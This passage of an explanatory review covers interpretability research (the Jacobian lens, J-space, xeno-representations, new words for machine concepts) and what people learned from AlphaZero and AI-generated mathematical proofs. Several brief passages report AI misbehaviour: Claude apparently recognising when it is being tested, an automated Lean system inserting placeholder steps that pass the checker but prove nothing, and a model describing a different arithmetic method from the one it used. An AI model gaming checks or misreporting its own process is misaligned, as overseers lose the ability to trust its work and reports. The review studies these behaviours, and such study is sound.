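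Researchers cannot directly check a claim about what a model suspects, so they can only test whether such claims vary with the situation as expected. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions of Claude's internal states suggested it recognised a test on 26% of problems from a well-known programming benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to seem more realistic, the rate of apparent recognition fell or stayed the same in every one. The descriptions therefore track something real, though the percentages do not measure how strongly the model suspects a test. The verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, is also a capable language model and may add inferences that the original model never made.

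### Concepts a model could put into words

The Jacobian lens, which researchers used in the Eiffel Tower experiment, gives a ranked list of words instead of a description. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed it to find activations that are in a position to influence what a model says, either immediately or later. They calculate how a slight change at one layer would affect the final layer, and average the result over many positions in 1,000 texts:

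J = average of ∂(final-layer activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

word scores = U × J × h

Here h is the list of activations to interpret, and U is the table the model uses to turn final-layer activations into a score for each word. The formula leaves out a rescaling step.

The average separates what an activation generally makes the model likely to say from its effect in one text. Suppose a small change raises the score for "spider" by 0.4 in each of three texts. It also raises the score for "eight" by 0.9 in the first text, which asks about legs, but not in the others. The averages are 0.4 for "spider" and 0.3 for "eight", so "spider" ranks higher.

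The lens assigns each word a direction in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as everything that can be made by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25 at a time. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but it had a large influence on what the model said. In one experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They took the activation pattern for a different item and split it into the part inside the J-space, typically 6% to 7% of its variance, and the rest. Swapping in the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped in the rest, scaled to the same strength.

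The share of variance is therefore a poor measure of importance. A natural language autoencoder that scores 0.8 could miss something crucial in the remaining 20%, or capture everything that affects the answer.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes what the rest of the network can do without relying on the J-space. Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the most active contents of the J-space reduced performance on multi-step reasoning to near zero, but Claude could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

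The lens therefore cannot put most of the model's activity into words. The parts of that activity that researchers have recognised are mostly mundane. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space with features from a sparse autoencoder, they found that the features outside it mainly concerned grammar and bookkeeping. Models track, for example, a word's part of speech or the length of a line, which people can easily describe.

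The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the J-space as closely similar in several ways to the workspace their field proposes for the human brain. This supports the convergence reading, since nobody designed Claude to have a workspace. But the resemblance is partial, because in the theory information circulates in the brain through recurrent connections, whereas Claude passes it forward through its layers. Gurnee and colleagues also chose their tests with the theory in mind.

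The lens can only return words from the model's vocabulary, which biases it towards human concepts. A concept such as "prompt injection", a hidden instruction meant to hijack a model, appears as two separate words. At some positions, nobody can make sense of the list of words it returns. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these lists are noise, concepts without a one-word name or real content people fail to recognise, and have not measured how common such lists are.

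### Xeno-representations

Pierucci and colleagues are interested in the last of these possibilities. They use the term *xeno-representation* for a structure that a model uses but that people have no adequate concept for. They propose that researchers label such a structure X and study it before anyone knows what it represents.

They count something as a candidate if researchers can find it reliably, altering it changes the model's computation or behaviour, and the available descriptions of it are poor or unstable.

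Almost any large change to a network will disrupt its behaviour, so the second criterion needs a comparison with random changes of the same size. Pierucci and colleagues also want researchers to search for candidates in one set of data and test them in another. They suggest weighing the results with a Bayes factor:

P(results | the structure has its own effect) / P(results | the change is only a general disturbance)

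If the results are 20 times as probable on the first hypothesis as on the second, the factor is 20. This would be good evidence that the structure matters, but it would not show that the structure is foreign to people.

Pierucci and colleagues do not report a confirmed xeno-representation, and their detailed examples are hypothetical. One, the "Echoid", makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a letter. A person can describe it completely in one sentence, so it does not fit their definition. A better example is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected turn in a piece of music and an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. People might call this "overturned expectations", but the feature would be a serious candidate only if that description, and every alternative, failed to predict when it was active.

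The unexplained parts of real models do not yet meet the criteria either. Nobody has shown that the unreadable word lists from the Jacobian lens come from stable structures that affect behaviour, or that no description fits the neurons Cammarata could not explain in Qwen3-32B.

The third criterion is the hardest to apply because it depends on what the person giving the description knows. The network that adds modulo 113 would have met all three criteria for researchers who had never learned trigonometry, but would no longer have met all three once they learned it.

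### Do researchers find only what they look for?

Pierucci and colleagues attribute the absence of examples to methods that start from human labels. A classifier trained to tell positive sentences from negative ones cannot discover a distinction missing from its labels. Success with such methods therefore provides almost no evidence about how much of a model consists of human concepts.

Methods that start without human labels are a better test, and they also find many familiar things. Mahner and colleagues derived dimensions from how vision models arranged photographs, and raters found the most universal dimensions much easier to read than the rest. If readable results came only from human labels, the universal dimensions should have been as hard to read as the others. Olah and colleagues also found high-low frequency detectors without looking for them, and worked out what they do only afterward.

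Pierucci and colleagues reply that researchers usually judge even these methods by whether people can label the results. This criticism is fair for much work on sparse autoencoders, where an unreadable feature may count as a failure. It applies less to Mahner and colleagues, who counted and reported the unreadable dimensions. Natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens are weak evidence on this question, since both can only output words, and the autoencoders are first trained to imitate Claude's summaries.

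The bias is therefore real but does not explain all the familiar results. A search without labels would be more informative in a model trained on something other than human writing, such as protein sequences.

Starting from a human idea is also less of a problem if the test can prove the idea wrong. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, began with a proposal from cognitive science about how a list of numbers could represent a sentence. Simply adding a pattern for each word would not be enough, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same. In the proposal, each word, or *filler*, combines with a *role* such as subject or object:

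representation = W × (cats ⊗ subject + chase ⊗ verb + dogs ⊗ object) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number for the word by every number for its role, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result.

Structure of this kind can be invisible in the numbers. Suppose a network codes A, B and C as 1, 2 and 3, so that the pair CA is (3, 1). If W turns (x, y) into (2x − y, x + 3y), CA becomes (5, 6) and AC becomes (−1, 10). A person looking at those numbers would not see the letters, but another part of the network can easily undo the change.

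McCoy and colleagues fitted formulas of this type to the activations of seven language models, then replaced the activations with the formulas' output, which left the models' behaviour largely unchanged. When they moved "clever" from one role to another, a model that had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. A formula also worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject, even though it had been fitted without any.

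A wrong description is unlikely to pass these tests, so the human starting point does not undermine the result. But the tasks came from arithmetic, logic, computer code and language, which people have described with symbols for centuries. Success on them does not show what a model uses for tasks people have never managed to describe with symbols.

### New words for machine concepts

If a model uses a concept that people lack, people could name it before they fully understand it. Hewitt and colleagues recommend using a new name even when the concept looks familiar. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept something like "sentiment-M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it may differ from what people mean by sentiment.

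They also tested a way to teach a language model new words. They added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google model, and trained only the list of numbers that represents it. The training examples were prompts containing the new word, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. All the other weights stayed fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

In two of their three experiments, Hewitt and colleagues used new words to teach Gemma human concepts. When they asked Gemma to "ensure" that an answer had between 600 and 1,000 words, it never complied on the instructions they tested. When they replaced "ensure" with a new word, many more answers were long enough. The other new word stood for variety, and they tested it by asking Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the right number within ten attempts 69% of the time (1 − (8/9)¹⁰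 ≈ 0.69). Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number even in 100 attempts. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses were much more varied.

The third experiment went in the opposite direction, from machine to human. Gemma wrote several answers to each request and scored them, and the researchers trained a new word, "good-M", to represent the difference between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma then gave an average score of 3.8 to answers requested as "extremely good-M" and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not good-M". When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good-M, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. This was consistent with its scoring, since it often gave refusals its lowest scores.

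The word good-M showed that Gemma rates refusals low, but ordinary English can already express that. The experiment also compared good-M with its own negation, so it does not show how far good-M differs from ordinary "good". All three experiments show that a model can use a new word consistently, but it is much harder to show that a person has learned a new concept from that word.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in existing words could probably convey any machine concept. They argue for new words mainly on practical grounds, since people can combine a short word with others, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". People would still have to learn what each new word means, and they expect this to work only if the concept lies just beyond what the learner already knows. This is why the people taught AlphaZero's chess concepts were grandmasters.

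## What people have learned from systems that outperform them

DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and became stronger than any person by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. Language models learn from human writing, so human concepts in them are not surprising. AlphaZero is therefore a cleaner test of whether a machine arrives at human concepts independently, and whether people can learn concepts from it that they don't already have.

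### Passed pawns without human games

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts in the program's neural network. Most of the concepts came from conventional chess programs, whose developers had already written them as code. The concepts ranged from simple ones, such as the passed pawn (a pawn that no enemy pawn can block or capture as it advances), to harder ones, such as mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and an overall judgement of who is winning.

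For each concept, the researchers fitted a formula to predict its value from a weighted sum of the network's activations, much as neuroscientists predict brain responses from a network. A formula might succeed just because the concept is easy to calculate from the board position, so they also tried to predict each concept from the network's raw input. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations, which suggests that the network had computed something relevant to those concepts.

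AlphaZero's judgements early in training depended mostly on material, the total value of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility became important later. A second training run developed concepts in a very similar way. But AlphaZero's preferences among opening moves changed in a different order from those of top human players over the history of chess.

The predictions also tended to be incomplete, and the errors were not just random noise, because the positions with the largest errors had features in common. AlphaZero may use slightly different versions of these concepts, or a weighted sum may be too simple to capture them. The method shows only a correlation, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, so a concept might be predictable even if AlphaZero never uses it to choose a move.

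These results are good evidence for convergence within chess. Passed pawns matter to anyone who plays the game, because a pawn that reaches the far side can become a queen. AlphaZero and human players faced the same rules, so the overlap is weaker evidence about systems that face different problems. Because the researchers mostly searched for concepts from a list of human ones, they could learn little about what else the network contained.

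### Four grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went looking for the rest. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge, which has to be useful for some task and free of irrelevant information. They represented each concept as a direction v in the network's activations and searched for the v that would

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

while still meeting the conditions that define the concept. Suppose the activations are (3, 2, 5) in a position where the concept applies and (1, 1, 5) in one where it doesn't. Multiplying each activation by the matching number in v and adding the results gives a score, and the first position has to score at least 1 more than the second. Both (0.5, 0, 0) and (0.3, 0.4, 0) achieve this. The numbers in the first add up to 0.5 and those in the second to 0.7, so the method chooses the first, which ignores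 everything except one activation.

AlphaZero combines its network with a search program that explores how a game might continue. Schut and colleagues used both because they wanted concepts that explain plans lasting several moves. Nobody had to label the concepts in advance.

They then kept only the concepts that seemed new to people, which they identified by comparing the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games with its activations on positions from human games. Suppose the activations for human games varied only in their first two numbers, while those for AlphaZero's games also varied in the third. A concept in the direction (0, 0, 1) would count as new, because no combination of the human directions could produce it. The human games covered a wider range of board positions, so greater variety on the board does not explain the extra directions in AlphaZero's games. Still,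 this test could count an idea as new when people understand it but rarely play it.

The researchers also filtered out concepts that were hard to teach. They gave examples of each concept to another AI program that did not know it, and kept the concept if the examples helped that program with a related task.

Schut and colleagues turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue their attack on that side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side, and no other plan keeps its advantage. The researchers relied on the grandmasters to work out the general pattern from examples, and did not try to put the ideas into words.

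All four players chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions than before. Their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans. Many of the concepts combined ordinary chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn habits about which ideas matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero never acquired them.

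The study is the most direct evidence that people can learn something from inside a superhuman system, but it included only four players. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance that all four improved. The study also had no control group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, or from noticing that quiet moves work better than obvious captures in these puzzles. A player who had noticed only that might choose the queen move without understanding the plan. The researchers also selected the positions to illustrate the concepts, so the results do not show whether the grandmasters would recognise the same ideas in their own games.

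The filters also limit the conclusion. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another program could learn, which removed many of those that people would be least likely to grasp. They showed that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts are learnable, but they did not measure what share.

### An algorithm from a language model

In 2026, language models began to solve many famous mathematical problems. The models had learned from the mathematical literature, so familiar ideas in their proofs are only weak evidence for convergence. But the proofs show whether people can follow arguments that nobody had found.

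Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) solved one of these problems in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a whole network. Their algorithm finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. The best earlier deterministic method was slower by a factor based on the inverse of the fast-growing Ackermann function. That factor is tiny for any network that could exist, so the improvement mattered more for theory than for practice. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls it a huge open problem for decades and says that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it.

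Khanna and his co-authors write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically by OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra. They verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Checking every step can be mechanical, but simplifying an argument requires seeing which parts are unnecessary. Their work is therefore better evidence of understanding than checking the argument alone would be.

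*Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on finding the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others, cited the result before the end of the month. AI helped develop and write that paper too, so the quick citation does not show how quickly people absorbed the ideas.

### Familiar ideas and "alien craziness"

Several of the year's other proofs used ideas that mathematicians recognised. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Park writes that the proof used class field towers, a tool from algebraic number theory that mathematicians had developed for quite different purposes. Nine mathematicians published an explanation the same day, after working to simplify and improve the argument.

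Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, describes another example. Suppose someone wants to colour every point of an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Seven colours are enough. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey proved that four are not, using a network of 1,581 points. When OpenAI announced a proof that five are not enough either, Gasarch assumed that its model had found a bigger network. Instead, the proof has two steps:

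1. If any colouring with five colours works, then a better-behaved kind, called weakly measurable, also works.
2. No weakly measurable colouring with five colours works.

Mathematicians had studied measurable colourings for decades, but using them to rule out every colouring was new. Gasarch could explain this strategy five days after OpenAI released the proof, although an outline is much easier to follow than the full proof.

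Two companies have also reached similar proofs separately. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a conjecture about the permanent, a relative of the determinant. For a grid of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row,

determinant = ad − bc
permanent = ad + bc

The formulas for the determinant and the permanent look almost the same, but the permanent is much harder to compute for large grids. The number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size, and the new proofs show that no fixed power is enough for the permanent. Aaronson's first impression was that both proofs use similar techniques and end with diagonalization, the method Cantor used to prove that a collection has more subsets than members. If he is right, separately developed systems converged here, though they had much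 of the same literature to learn from and there may be few ways to prove the result.

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture looked much stranger. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding approximate solutions even slightly better than a standard method's is NP-hard. Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, said in messages quoted in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI's proof uses a bizarre new code, a scheme for encoding information, which builds on itself recursively. She called the code "some alien craziness", and it resembled neither of the two she mentioned from her field.

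Her other complaints were about the writing. The paper left steps unexplained and cited irrelevant work, and she could not read it without AI help. When she asked Astra what one component was for, it pieced together an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, similarly criticizes the whole release, which spread 372 results over 719 documents. She argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and which are well known, and that OpenAI did not do this.

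A badly written proof can make an ordinary idea look alien. The new code may also be unfamiliar in a deeper way, but Moshkovitz sent her messages the night OpenAI released the paper, so they record her first reaction rather than a failure to learn. She thought a proof using a more natural code might exist, and that mathematicians had a lot to learn from "the aliens".

### Checked by a computer

A proof can be certain even if nobody understands it. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote that so far people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs, although several already had Lean versions.

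The most famous example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and had no written explanation. A day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics certified that the proof was correct. They had confirmed that

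- the statement in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis;
- the code runs without errors;
- the code proves that statement and not an altered one; and
- several independently written checkers accept the proof.

Their statement left other mathematicians to explain the new ideas. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

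The proof's length was a poor guide to how much there was to understand. Alpöge first said that a written version would take more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later admitted this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000, most of it probably unnecessary. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Luke Sernau, other colleagues at Anthropic and Claude rewrote the proof within five days in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length. At five seconds a line, reading the original aloud would take 2.7 years nonstop, and the short version a little over four days. Sernau's team also released an edition that is easier to read, which is about four times as long as the short one.

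Rubinstein has used Claude and other AI tools to write a guide to the proof in the style of classical number theory. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it derives from thirteen further statements. It does not prove any of the thirteen outright, so a reader can follow the outline of the proof but still has to rely on the computer for much of the argument.

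Early descriptions of the proof mention existing mathematics. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that it seemed to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of deep links between number theory and other fields. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises comments by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tao had said in March that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes that experts have so far seen no need for a new type of mathematics. These are impressions from the first days,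 and people who know the existing theories are likely to notice those theories first.

### How long understanding takes

Tao ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them, and he put the Riemann proof last. The other two showed that a smooth fluid flow can break down in a finite time. One proved this for the Euler equations, which describe the flow of an idealised fluid, and was written in a form that people can read. The other proved it for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction within the fluid. Its overall strategy was clear, but it still needed a properly written paper.

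Two of the Euler authors had been through this process before, in September, when they released a proof for a version of the equations with an outside force. Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that the arguments contained significant AI input and that the authors had spent weeks reworking them. One author explained some of the key ideas to him by phone. The broad strategy was to keep adding small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow and have the slower parts of the flow amplify them. Two other mathematicians had developed this approach earlier, so experts already knew much of the vocabulary.

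Torres reports that Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distil the ideas in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But the number theorist Jack Thorne has already lectured on it to a packed theatre in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. A delay of years would not be evidence that human minds cannot understand the proof, because mathematicians also need years to absorb some of each other's work.

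Checking a proof by computer requires people who understand what the computer has checked. Park describes an attempt to translate the Erdős disproof into Lean with an automated system. The system filled gaps in Lean's library with placeholders that the computer accepted but that proved nothing. The checked proof can also differ from the one people read. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. In such a case the theorem is secure, but a mathematician who studies the written argument does not learn why the checked one works.

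### What a finished proof leaves out

Mathematicians could understand every line of a proof without knowing how a model found it. Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search through chess moves, but the proof does not show which patterns in Claude's activations made some attempts look more promising than others. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it explained the method taught in school but had used a different one. A clear proof may likewise not reflect the process the model used to find it.

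Human proofs also leave out false starts and hunches, but mathematicians can ask each other about them and have the same kind of brain. Alpöge guided Claude for months, so he has some idea of how the Riemann proof developed, although he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Torres reports that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, so those results involved no long collaboration to learn from.

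Lean proofs also can't show the concepts that would matter most to the alien-structure reading. Every object in a Lean proof has a definition that leads back, through a chain that may be very long, to basic definitions that people wrote. If a model relied on a distinction that no description captures, that distinction could help it find a proof but could not appear in the proof itself.

The grandmaster study is more directly tied to the system's internal computation, because its concepts came from AlphaZero's activations. But the players saw only positions and moves, so they may have formed different ideas that lead to the same moves, just as two networks can add numbers correctly by different methods. A stronger test would combine the two kinds of evidence. Researchers would extract a concept from a model's activations while it works on a proof, teach the concept to mathematicians, and see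 whether it helps them with a problem that the model has not solved.
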